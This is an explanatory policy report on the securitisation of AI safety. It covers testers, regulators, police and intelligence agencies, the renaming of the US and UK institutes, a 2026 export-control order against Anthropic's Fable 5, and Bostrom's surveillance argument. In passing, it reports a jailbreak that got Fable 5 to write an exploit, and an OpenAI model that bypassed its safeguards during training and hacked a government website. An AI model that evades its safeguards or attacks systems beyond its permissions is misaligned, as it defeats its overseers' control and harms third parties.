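# Securitisation of AI Safety and the Separation of Safety Authority from Surveillance and Enforcement

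## Safety bodies, security agencies and enforcers

The securitisation of AI safety is the growing tendency of governments and companies to treat the dangers of artificial intelligence as security threats for police forces and intelligence agencies to handle. They once left these dangers to engineers, researchers and a few small civilian testing units. The two groups use what they learn differently. If an AI model gives dangerous answers, for example, an engineer wants to repair the model, while a detective wants to know who was asking.

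The securitisation of AI safety has been accompanied by a debate about which powers one body should hold, and what happens when it combines them. Some people hold that the officials who study a dangerous technology should work apart from those who watch people and punish them. Others answer that the threats are real, that intelligence agencies have expertise nobody else has, and that barriers between offices can lead to deaths. The terms of the debate need care because officials use "safety", "security" and "enforcement" loosely, sometimes within a single document.

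### Safety and security

Safety is the prevention of harm from any source, while security is defence against an adversary who intends harm and will adapt to defences. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), a short piece from an American advocacy group, illustrates the difference with aviation, where engineers do safety work because a wing can crack without anyone intending it, and airport staff who screen bags do security work. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both, including when the subject is AI. A translator who finds "AI *anquan*" in an official text therefore has to choose between "safety" and "security", even though the writer may not have distinguished them.

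Suppose a user asks an AI model how a dangerous pathogen spreads and how a laboratory would grow it. A student might follow the model's confident but mistaken advice on precautions and fall ill, which would be a safety failure with no adversary involved. If the model instead helped someone who wanted to infect other people, that would be a security failure. Both users could ask the question in exactly the same words, and the company that runs the model may have no way to tell them apart.

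Official usage blurs the line further. The US National Security Agency (NSA), on the web page of its *Super Intelligence Security Center*, describes its field as protecting systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing", which would cover plenty of faults that no attacker caused. The next sentence on the page narrows the field to attacks, thefts and damage. ("Super Intelligence" here means ordinary AI. An executive order of September 2026 told federal agencies to use the new term and gave it the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence, and agencies now mix the two, as Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.)

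In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025), then the British technology secretary, wrote that the country's AI Security Institute works on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, all of which involve a human perpetrator. Ten days earlier, the Center for AI Policy had complained that such a remit was like ignoring the safety of an aeroplane and worrying only about the pilot. The complaint applies to Kyle's list but is not quite fair to him, because his letter ends with a warning that risks may also come from the models themselves.

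### Testing, watching and two kinds of enforcement

Safety authority is the power to test, investigate and set standards for a technology in order to prevent harm. Car safety is a clear example, which the Associated Press used in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety agency, puts dummies in cars and crashes the cars into walls. Its researchers analyse the data, share the results with the public and set national standards. They don't need to know who drives which car, or where, to do this work.

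In this report, surveillance means the systematic collection of information about people in order to watch, influence or punish them. Epidemiologists also use the word for counting cases of a disease, but they keep systematic records about people in order to stop outbreaks. Their work becomes surveillance in this report's sense when somebody uses the records to watch, influence or punish the patients.

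"Enforcement" has two senses that are often confused. Regulatory enforcement means the fines, orders and licences that make companies follow safety rules. Law enforcement means police and prosecutors investigating and punishing people for crimes. The road safety agency has regulatory power, so it can order a manufacturer to recall a dangerous car and penalise one that refuses, while the police stop drunk drivers. The agency does not need to tap telephones to order a recall, and there is no obvious reason why an AI regulator should be different. It may need to fine a developer heavily, or keep a model off the market, without having police or surveillance powers over the model's users.

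Confusing power over developers with power over users can do damage in both directions. A reader who fears a police state may hear "AI enforcement" and oppose a regulator that could act only against companies. A minister who wants the police to see users' conversations can describe the plan as giving the safety body enforcement powers. It helps to ask whom a proposed power would apply to. According to *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (MLex, 2026), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, called in July 2026 for a regulator that could compel developers to hand over models for testing, set conditions for release and intervene when harm appears. These powers would all apply to developers, and none requires identifying users.

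American policy currently takes the opposite approach. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on 2 June 2026, strengthens law enforcement against individuals but adds no regulatory enforcement against companies. It sets up a voluntary scheme under which developers can give the government early access to their models, and it rules out reading that scheme as authority for compulsory licensing. A separate section directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers.

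### Who wants to know what

Four officials might take an interest in the user who asked about the pathogen: a model tester, a regulator, a police officer and an intelligence analyst.

Testers focus on a model's answer and whether it provides "uplift", meaning help beyond what the person already knew. They want to know whether a novice with the answer would get further than a novice with a textbook. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency in the Commerce Department, has published draft guidance on evaluating uplift, which is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

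Chemistry offers a neighbouring example of such testing. The data company Scale AI worked with the testing unit inside NIST to build DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions. The questions are "dual-use", meaning that an honest chemist and a poisoner might both ask them. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at the time) on them. FedScoop reported in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that the models were generally right about half the time and the best about two-thirds of the time. More worryingly, models that recognised a question as potentially dual-use still answered it in most cases, and how readily they answered did not follow the balance of risk and benefit as the researchers had expected.

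Scale learned all this without involving any members of the public. Experts curated the questions, and Scale kept the data private so that the models could not have seen the test before. Real conversations would also help, because the public finds tricks that experts do not think of, but a tester can study those conversations with the names removed. Without further powers, the tester can only tell the developer where its safeguards fail, warn the rest of government and perhaps publish the results.

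A regulator would investigate the company, not just the single answer. It would ask whether the developer tested for this kind of answer before release, whether the safeguards work as often as the developer claimed, and whether the developer reported the failure when it found out. One alarming exchange about a pathogen is a reason to ask for the company's records. If they show failings, a regulator with the right powers could order a fix, impose a fine or hold back the next model. The user can stay anonymous here too.

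Police officers need to identify the user and look for intent and preparation, because asking about a disease is seldom a crime and most of those who ask are presumably students, nurses, novelists or worried parents. They therefore need the user's name and address, earlier conversations and perhaps orders for laboratory equipment. They could then question the user, ask a court for a search warrant or make an arrest. If the case goes to trial, a prosecutor must prove it, and the defence can challenge the evidence.

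An intelligence analyst also wants the user's name, but would keep it for longer and seek it on weaker grounds, even if no crime had occurred. The analyst would ask whom the user talks to, whether a foreign state or an armed group is behind the question, and who else has been asking similar questions. The agency could store the exchange, watch the user for years and never reveal that it had done so. Agencies have reason to be interested. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) cites the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, on rogue actors' interest in AI for reconnaissance, attack methods and biological weapons.

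The tester and the regulator can do nearly all of their work without the one fact that the police officer and the analyst need most. But the developer often holds the answer, the test records and the account details in the same place, so any of the four could obtain more information from the company than their job requires.

### The institutions and their powers in December 2026

**CAISI**, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the testing unit inside NIST. NIST's page under the unit's new official name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes a body that makes voluntary agreements with developers, runs unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and works with the intelligence agencies, among others, on evaluations. The page mentions no power to compel or fine. By May 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft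 and xAI had signed agreements, and the unit had completed more than 40 pre-release evaluations, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*.

Nobody in government or industry has a legal duty to heed CAISI, and no statute sets out its duties. Its lack of binding force became clear when the Commerce Department used export controls to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. CAISI seems to have tested the technology days earlier, but its findings apparently had little effect on the decision, as Transformer reported in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Transformer also reported that the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June. The stop cannot have been total, since NIST lists an assessment of a Chinese model published in the middle of that month.

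**UK AISI**, the AI Security Institute, does similar work for the British government on a larger budget, about eight times CAISI's annual $10 million by the Associated Press count. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says the institute "is not a regulator" and lists the lack of any statutory power to obtain models, or to restrict or halt their deployment, among the gaps in British law. The institute relies on the goodwill of companies, most of them American, and it can lose access to their models for reasons that have nothing to do with the companies. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked them to withhold new models from the British testers until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Access came back after 17 days, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). The institute has no police powers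 either, but Kyle told Parliament that its criminal misuse team carries out research with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing.

**The EU AI Office**, part of the European Commission, is the closest body in this group to a dedicated AI regulator. The EU's AI Act of 2024 lets the Commission, working through the Office, demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall one. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, these enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. They apply to developers and do not give the Office authority to investigate a user who asks a model about a pathogen.

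**The Federal Trade Commission** (FTC) protects American consumers and polices competition. It has no AI-specific statute and relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. AI Law Wiki's *United States Federal Authorities* lists a policy statement on AI that the commission issued in March 2026. The FTC can demand documents and testimony and sue companies, and it refers criminal matters to the Justice Department. In the pathogen case, it would act on the company's own promises. If a developer advertised a model that refuses such questions, and the model answers them, the advertisement may be deceptive. The FTC would need outside expertise to judge whether the answer was dangerous.

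**The NSA** collects foreign signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and defends government systems. Its authority to collect comes mainly from Executive Order 12333 and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. To target a person inside the United States, the government generally needs an order from a special court. The agency cannot arrest or prosecute anyone, but it may pass evidence of a crime to those who can. Under the June order, its director decides which AI models have strong enough cyber abilities to fall within the government's voluntary early-access scheme. The scheme's terms are hard for outsiders to judge because the government finished the framework in August but had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

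### Powers at one table

In the United States, at least, these powers are formally fairly well separated. CAISI tests AI models, the FTC can sue companies, the Justice Department prosecutes and the NSA intercepts communications. But the people who hold these powers are working more closely together. In October 2026 President Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy and chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead it. Eastern Eye, in *Trump's AI power move*, named the chairman of the FTC and the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering among the other members, but nobody from NIST.

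Agencies do not gain each other's legal powers by sitting on the same task force. The FTC cannot intercept messages just because its chairman meets the intelligence chief, and the NSA cannot fine a developer. But agencies can share information and priorities more easily than legal powers, so a developer that hands over its safety records may reasonably wonder who else will read them. The user who asked about the pathogen has more at stake than the developer, because a tester's finding about a model can harm that user once someone attaches the user's name to it.

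## Securitisation: how a risk becomes a security threat

Scholars of international relations use "securitisation" to mean presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts measures outside normal politics. For example, a government that learns an AI model will explain how to grow a pathogen can ask the developer for a better safeguard, or it can ask for the names of everyone who asked the model about it. Its choice depends partly on how officials describe the danger to the people whose consent they need.

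### How the theory works

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out securitisation theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They wanted to explain how matters such as migration and pollution had joined armies and missiles on lists of security problems. They argued that somebody puts such matters there, mainly by talking about them in a particular way.

Securitisation begins when a speaker, usually someone with authority such as a minister, a general or a famous scientist, claims that a danger threatens the survival of something that deserves protection, and that if people wait, there may be nothing left to protect. The thing to be protected, called the "referent object", might be a state, a nation, a way of life or the whole of humanity. The theory calls the speaker's claim a securitising move. The move succeeds if an audience, perhaps a parliament or the voters,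 accepts the claim firmly enough to tolerate emergency measures it would otherwise have refused, such as secrecy, detention without trial or the suspension of ordinary procedure. The audience's acceptance has to make those measures possible, but the government does not have to take them at once.

Suppose a minister tells parliament that AI models will let terrorists start a pandemic within a year, and asks for the power to read every user's conversations. If parliament agrees, the case has all five elements of securitisation: a speaker, a threatened object, a claim about survival, a willing audience and an emergency measure. If parliament instead asks for an ordinary bill, the minister has made a securitising move, but it has failed.

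A securitised threat may still be real. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) stresses that a successful securitisation shows only that the speaker was persuasive. The minister may be right about the pandemic. A grave danger can also go unsecuritised for decades. Road crashes kill more than a million people a year worldwide, and governments still deal with them through ordinary measures such as speed limits and seat belts. The theory therefore does not support using "securitised" as a polite word for "exaggerated".

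Desecuritisation, the reverse process, moves an issue out of emergency mode and back into ordinary political bargaining. Wæver, who developed the idea, generally preferred this outcome, because in ordinary politics opponents can object, amend and appeal. An issue can be desecuritised without anyone declaring the danger over. Aviation, for example, is dangerous and heavily regulated, but an airline that loses its licence can usually find out why and contest the decision.

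The French scholar Didier Bigo doubted that speeches play so large a part in turning a risk into a security threat. *Security and Immigration* (2002) looks at how police officers, border guards and intelligence staff compete for budgets and missions, link their databases, draw up profiles and apply methods designed for terrorists to migrants. After some years of joint teams and shared forms, migration looks like a policing problem because the police are dealing with it, even if nobody has announced an emergency. Someone applying Bigo's account to AI would look less at what the minister said than at who had joined the testing unit's teams and which records they could open.

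Olaf Corry's objection, in *Securitisation and 'Riskification'* (2012), came from climate policy. Politicians there often used alarming language, but they responded with emissions targets and flood planning, and with few emergency powers. Corry called this pattern riskification. The speaker describes conditions that make harm possible, rather than an enemy about to strike, and the response is precaution through safety margins, better governance and plans that run for decades. Applied to AI, a minister focused on risks would want fewer models that could help a poisoner, while one focused on threats would want to catch the poisoner. Precaution is gentler than emergency rule, but it has no natural end because the risk can only be managed, not eliminated.

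### Twenty-five American texts

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells used these ideas to study how influential Americans talk about AI. They gathered 25 "speech acts", meaning official documents and public statements by people with the standing to be heard. The texts came from government bodies, technical and scientific groups, and the press (CNN and the *New York Times*). They used text-analysis software to tag passages with 30 codes, some drawn from the theory and others added after a first reading. They counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together. "Security" came up 1,367 times, "risk" 1,135 times and "threat" 383 times.

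Within the government, they found both patterns that the theorists describe. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mostly follows the logic of risk. The code "regulation" made up 20.3 per cent of the codings in that document, and "militarization" 1.6 per cent. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body that advised the president and Congress, the proportions were 3.3 and 10.7 per cent, and the commissioners referred to China 696 times. Scientists tended to speak of humanity as the thing in danger, and theorists call securitisation on that scale macrosecuritisation. The best-known example is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement in 2023, which put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

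Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells attribute these differences first to mandates. Defence and security bodies look for adversaries because that is their job, and rivalry with China gives them one. Administrative agencies already have rules and procedures for managing risks, so they fit AI into those. Scientists gain influence by speaking about dangers that cross borders. Political party may also matter, since most of the documents that emphasise threats date from Donald Trump's first term, but Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells regard that pattern as inconclusive, and one of Trump's orders from 2020 uses more of the language of risk.

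They expect both threat language and risk language to have drawbacks. Threat language can draw money away from other priorities and strengthen surveillance and control. Risk language can make insecurity feel permanent, so that people begin to police themselves. On balance, they prefer to manage AI as a risk and eventually move it into conventional politics. They also observe that much AI policy never needed securitising. Biden's order required developers to report on the training and testing of large models, much as drug companies and aircraft makers report on their products. But a system in which the government registered, monitored and controlled every model above a certain capability would probably be possible only if the public already saw AI as a security threat.

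Twenty-five texts can illustrate two ways of talking about AI, but they can't show how common either one is. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells picked government reports that explicitly discussed AI in connection with national security, technological risks or emerging threats, so a high count for "security" was almost guaranteed. The comparison between the executive order and the commission's report has a similar weakness, because a national security commission would write about the military under any president. More seriously, word counts don't measure how an audience responds, and the study contains no evidence that the language persuaded anyone or led to any measure. Its arguments about consequences are sensible, but they rest on theory and history rather than on the corpus.

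### Does threat language persuade people?

Survey researchers have tested the audience's role in the theory more directly by varying the justification for a policy and measuring whether support changes. The broadest evidence comes from International Social Survey Programme data on more than 22,000 people in 29 countries. Respondents accepted surveillance measures significantly more often when they heard a security reason for them. The effect was strong in liberal democracies but reversed in rather autocratic countries, where people seem to distrust the justification.

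The nearest AI example of the size of such an effect concerns weapons. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2015 online experiment in the United States. Support for autonomous weapons was 61 per cent when researchers presented them as protecting American soldiers and as more effective than the alternatives, and 41 per cent when they presented them as offensive and no more effective. The 20-point gap is large, but the researchers changed two things at once, so nobody can tell how much of it came from the talk of protection. Supporting a weapon aimed at foreign soldiers is also a much smaller sacrifice for respondents than accepting a system that reads their own messages.

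Whether people accept a security claim also depends on who makes it. *Security vs. civil liberties*, which reports a 2022 survey experiment in Germany, argues that people's willingness to accept restrictions depends partly on how closely their ideology matches that of the policymakers and that of the terrorists. *Liberties and Partisanship under Straining US-China Relations* (bin Oslan, 2025) similarly argues that citizens may support the erosion of liberties if politicians from their own party call for it in the name of national security. If so, a warning about AI from one party's politicians could win over that party's supporters while hardening the other party's supporters against it.

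These experiments dealt with terrorists, soldiers and foreign states, so how far their findings apply to AI surveillance is a guess. A model that escapes its developer's control is a threat with no human enemy. In a master's thesis on emergency policies, Do notes that little research has examined whether such a threat is as easy to securitise as a human one. Officials who want public support may therefore find it easier to talk about hackers and terrorists than about faulty models, even when they worry more about the models.

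### Two institutes change their names

In 2025 the British and American governments removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI testing institutes. Neither renaming has all five elements of securitisation, though many people cite them as examples of it.

Kyle announced the British change on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference, an annual gathering of defence and foreign-policy officials. In the UK government's accompanying press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he promised protection from people who would use AI against "our institutions, democratic values, and way of life". In the theory's terms, Kyle is the speaker, the institutions, values and way of life are the threatened object, and his statement comes close to a claim about survival. But the list of dangers also included fraud, which is a serious crime but does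 not threaten the existence of the United Kingdom.

The audience is harder to identify. Ten days after the announcement, Kyle wrote to the chair of the parliamentary committee that oversees science and technology to tell her what he had done. He wrote that the change matched "public expectations", but he didn't ask the public or Parliament to approve anything. There was no emergency measure either. The institute gained no power to compel companies or inspect users. Its research was to support a planned offence of owning AI tools optimised to make images of child sexual abuse, but that offence was a matter for ordinary criminal law. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

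Bigo's account fits better. On the new criminal misuse team, AI researchers worked with the Home Office, and the government also promised closer ties with the national security community. Partnerships like these can change what an institute's staff notice, whatever the minister says about continuity. A researcher who spends each week with police officials will probably come to see more of AI's dangers as crimes. However, the joint work the government described was research, and the announcement did not give the Home Office access to users' conversations.

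The American renaming is stranger, because Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, used it to attack security arguments while giving the renamed unit, CAISI, a remit full of security work. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, issued in June 2025, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", which looks like an attempt at desecuritisation. But CAISI would test for dangerous capabilities, look for back doors in foreign adversaries' AI systems and develop evaluation methods with the Defense Department. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition. Lutnick was asking companies to worry less about regulation and more about foreign rivals, but he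 did not ask anyone to accept emergency measures, and the agreements with developers remained voluntary.

### The export-control order of June 2026

A year later the same commerce secretary took the US government's most forceful step yet against an AI company. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. On 12 June a letter from Lutnick barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. It restored access on 1 July,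 19 days after the order.

The trigger was a report by researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak") and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code to exploit the flaw. How much this mattered is disputed. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the government's case as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, presented it publicly. Sacks compared what the jailbreak made possible to a working cyber weapon, and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw in its safeguards or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the findings were minor, and later reported that every other model it tested, including a much smaller one, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but its claim, unlike the government's reasons, is specific enough for outsiders to check.

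The emergency measure in this case is clear. Hundreds of millions of people were using the withdrawn model, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). But most of the argument that should have come first is missing. Lutnick wrote to one company in private. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no basis for the restrictions, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report. He did cite two legal provisions. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that one allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other covers goods that a foreign military's intelligence service might use. A Harvard Law Review essay notes that he did not explain which intelligence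 uses the models made possible. So there was a speaker and a very general threatened object, but no stated claim that anything's survival was at risk.

No one put the case to an audience beforehand, either. At a congressional hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, confirmed that other departments had conducted no review and said that none was required. He said the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks and that assessing models was CAISI's job. S&P Global (2026) reported that Democrats objected to making major policy through private letters, and that a Republican, Keith Self, asked whether Congress should be scrutinising the bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. They raised these concerns after the government had lifted the order.

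Buzan and his co-authors argued that where a danger persists, states build the sense of urgency into permanent institutions, and officials can then act on it without making the case afresh each time. Congress arguably consented to this when it passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018, but it is doubtful that its consent extended to restricting access to an AI model. Rozenshtein notes that officials had never before used export controls for that purpose, and that using American software from abroad had not traditionally counted as an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring such remote access under the law, which suggests that its members did not think the law already covered it.

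The choice of target raises a further doubt. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. It was also in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models* recounts how the Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and how the company sued. These facts are consistent with either retaliation or a hurried response by officials who took a partner's warning seriously. Because the government published neither the order nor its reasons, outsiders have no good way to tell which it was, and this is one of the main practical objections to emergency measures.

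Lifting the order ended the emergency but did not return the matter to ordinary politics. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refuses more harmless requests. It also promised the government expanded early access to its most capable models, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and its threat intelligence before publication. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that OpenAI limited the release of its next model to partners approved by the administration. Kessler told the House committee that developers who ignore the government's voluntary testing scheme now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal".

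Desecuritisation would have meant passing a law with published criteria, a set procedure and a right to contest the decision. Anthropic and Rozenshtein both asked for something similar, and Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block an unsafe model. Such a law might keep more models off the market than Lutnick's letter did.

The order also gave developers a reason to learn more about their users. Anthropic had to block all users because it could not tell which ones were foreign. A company that fears a similar order could protect its business by checking passports in advance, which would leave it with a file linking real names to conversations. As far as the public record shows, nobody in the government asked for such a file. But an order based on nationality makes the user's name necessary, whereas the tester and the regulator in the pathogen case could do their work without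 it.

### What the security frame gains and loses

Those who favour treating AI as a security matter can point to real attackers and real accidents. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. On 22 October 2026 governments and companies around the world took websites offline because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many sites depend on. Two days later the British government announced another £120 million for its AI Security Institute and £100 million for a laboratory to detect and track biological threats, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Officials had presumably planned the spending before the PHP scare, but they justified it by citing cyber and biological dangers. A finance ministry seems very unlikely to give such sums to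 a body that studies bias in hiring software.

Security agencies also know things that civilian researchers do not. To judge whether a model would help a hacker, a tester needs to know what hackers can already do, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre tracks this as part of its daily work. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that when a state makes its developers remove dangerous biological knowledge from their models, it also makes other states safer, even if it acted only for itself. They point out that governments first gave up their biological weapons programmes for reasons of national security, and negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention afterwards.

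Rivalry between states can spoil this effect, as British testers seem to have found when they temporarily lost access to new American models in September 2026. Britain is a close ally with an experienced testing team, but a government that regards a model as a national asset may hesitate to let even an ally look for faults that threaten both countries.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) make a more technical criticism in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. Both work at the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry. They start from the risk threshold, the level of risk above which somebody has to act. American engineers developed such thresholds for nuclear power in the middle of the Cold War. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of the field, proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life.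 Starr thought that in a democracy, engineers should measure the risk and public institutions should decide how much to tolerate.

Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies and some AI safety groups of using an arms race with China to take that decision for themselves. They call the result "safety revisionism". Their best example is the safety case, which in older industries is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use. AI developers have borrowed the term for claims such as that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without quantifying how unlikely that must be or defining catastrophe. A general who hears that a model has a safety case may then assume that it has passed the kind of test a reactor or an aircraft must pass. The armed forces could end up adopting, in the name of national security, unreliable systems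 that an enemy can exploit.

Khlaaf and Myers West treat claims about dangerous capabilities as largely speculative. That part of their argument is weaker now, because an OpenAI model has since bypassed its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website. The history they cite also counts against their argument. Starr worked on the atomic bomb and wrote his thresholds during an actual arms race, so a sense of national danger does not by itself prevent careful safety standards. Nobody had agreed on thresholds for general-purpose AI, so the security frame could not have displaced any. It would be fairer to argue that talk of a race makes it easier to put off setting them.

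That is a strong charge, and the June order supports it. Anthropic admitted afterwards that the industry had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is, and that governments had no agreed standard for when to act. No limit had been set, so Lutnick could not have said which one Fable had crossed. With a threshold, the two sides could at least have argued about a measurement.

Critics of the British renaming worried instead about what the institute would stop examining. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. One critic, quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, accepted that national security was an essential duty but objected that bias had been "explicitly cut out" of the remit. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) focused on the new ties with the Ministry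 of Defence and warned that frontier models have weaknesses that could themselves endanger national security.

Kyle said his department would deal with bias through other programmes. This division of work is reasonable, since a small institute can't study everything, but a programme that funds remedies for bias is no substitute for a laboratory that can test the most powerful models before their public release. The arrangement also depended on a department that the government decided to scrap in July 2026, when it moved AI policy to the Cabinet Office, as reported in MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026). Bias and security overlap once the police use AI themselves. A system that picks out suspects may catch some real attackers and still flag innocent people from one ethnic group far more often than others, and a testing body that looks only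 for attackers is unlikely to notice that disparity.

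## The argument from catastrophic risk to mass surveillance

The export-control order of June 2026 affected one company and its customers, but a more general argument about catastrophic risk would, if it holds, justify surveillance of everyone. The argument is that if a technology would let a handful of people kill millions, preventing its use could require everyone to wear a camera around their neck. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this argument most fully in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), though he stopped short of endorsing its conclusion.

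### From dangerous inventions to watching everyone

Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn. Most inventions so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it, and nobody can put a ball back. As an example, he imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments could not keep the secret for long or confiscate all the glass, and sooner or later some people would destroy cities. Bostrom thinks it was luck that real nuclear weapons turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make.

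As a case for surveillance, the strongest version of the argument runs like this:

1. Some technology may one day let a single person or a small group cause death on an enormous scale.
2. Among billions of people, a few would use it.
3. Deterrence, secrecy and restrictions on the technology would not stop all of them.
4. Only near-universal monitoring, with police ready to step in at once, would stop them.
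5. The lives saved would outweigh the costs of the monitoring, including the loss of freedom.

It would follow that governments should build such a system, preferably before the technology arrives.

Bostrom illustrates the monitoring with a thought experiment he calls the "High-tech Panopticon", after an 18th-century design for a prison in which one guard could see every cell. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the pictures and sound as they arrive. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" watches the feed and can question the wearer or send the police or a drone. The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until investigators need to see them. People may remove the tag only in places with enough sensors of their own, which include most buildings. Bostrom calculates that if the price fell to about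 $140 per person per year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of global output. The $140 is an assumption about future prices, and he does not break it down.

Bostrom calls it an open question whether the urn contains a black ball, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it doesn't. He argues that if it does, that is a considerable reason to strengthen surveillance. He says very little about the reasons against, which he regards as well known, and does not judge which side is stronger overall. Readers often miss that he leaves this open. The critical essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* described his plan as a one-size-fits-all antidote. After a commenter objected, its author admitted to sloppy wording and agreed that Bostrom was giving one reason to be weighed against others.

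### Who would do it, and what else might stop them

Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, and Bostrom can't prove that one exists. But a technology could be a black ball even if it were much harder to use than his glass-and-metal bomb. If five semi-skilled people could, with a year's work, make a germ that kills billions after a single release, one such group succeeding anywhere would be enough to cause a catastrophe. Uplift tests on AI models can partly show how close the world is to that point.

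It is also hard to deny that somebody would try to cause a catastrophe. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is beyond deterrence, which would mean over 8,000 people worldwide. Critics answer that hardly anyone wants a global catastrophe, since most murderers and even most terrorists have narrower aims. Those who do want one often lack the skill. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological attack failed. It then killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995. The danger comes from people who have both the wish and the ability, and easier technology would increase their number even if nobody's wishes changed. Persuasion might do little to reduce the risk. Bostrom suggests that halving the number of would-be destroyers might reduce it by only 5 or 10 per cent, because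 one could be enough.

The claim that milder measures would fail is weaker. Bostrom is right that threats of punishment do not deter people who are ready to die, that other scientists rediscover what is kept secret, and that nobody can lock up ingredients that are already everywhere. This shows that no single measure is a complete solution. The case for the panopticon needs the stronger claim that all the measures together would still leave an intolerable risk.

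Many defences also need no information about any person. Clean air and vaccines protect people from a germ regardless of who released it, and fixing a flaw in a program stops anyone from exploiting it. When AI models found the flaws in PHP in October 2026, website operators could protect themselves without knowing who might attack. Bostrom favours such measures and would like protective technologies to arrive before the dangerous ones. But he argues that a defence may come too late or not exist at all, and that nobody can stockpile a vaccine against an unforeseen invention. He has a point, but it means the case for watching people depends heavily on the technology, and is much stronger for his imaginary bomb than for a germ that good air filters could stop.

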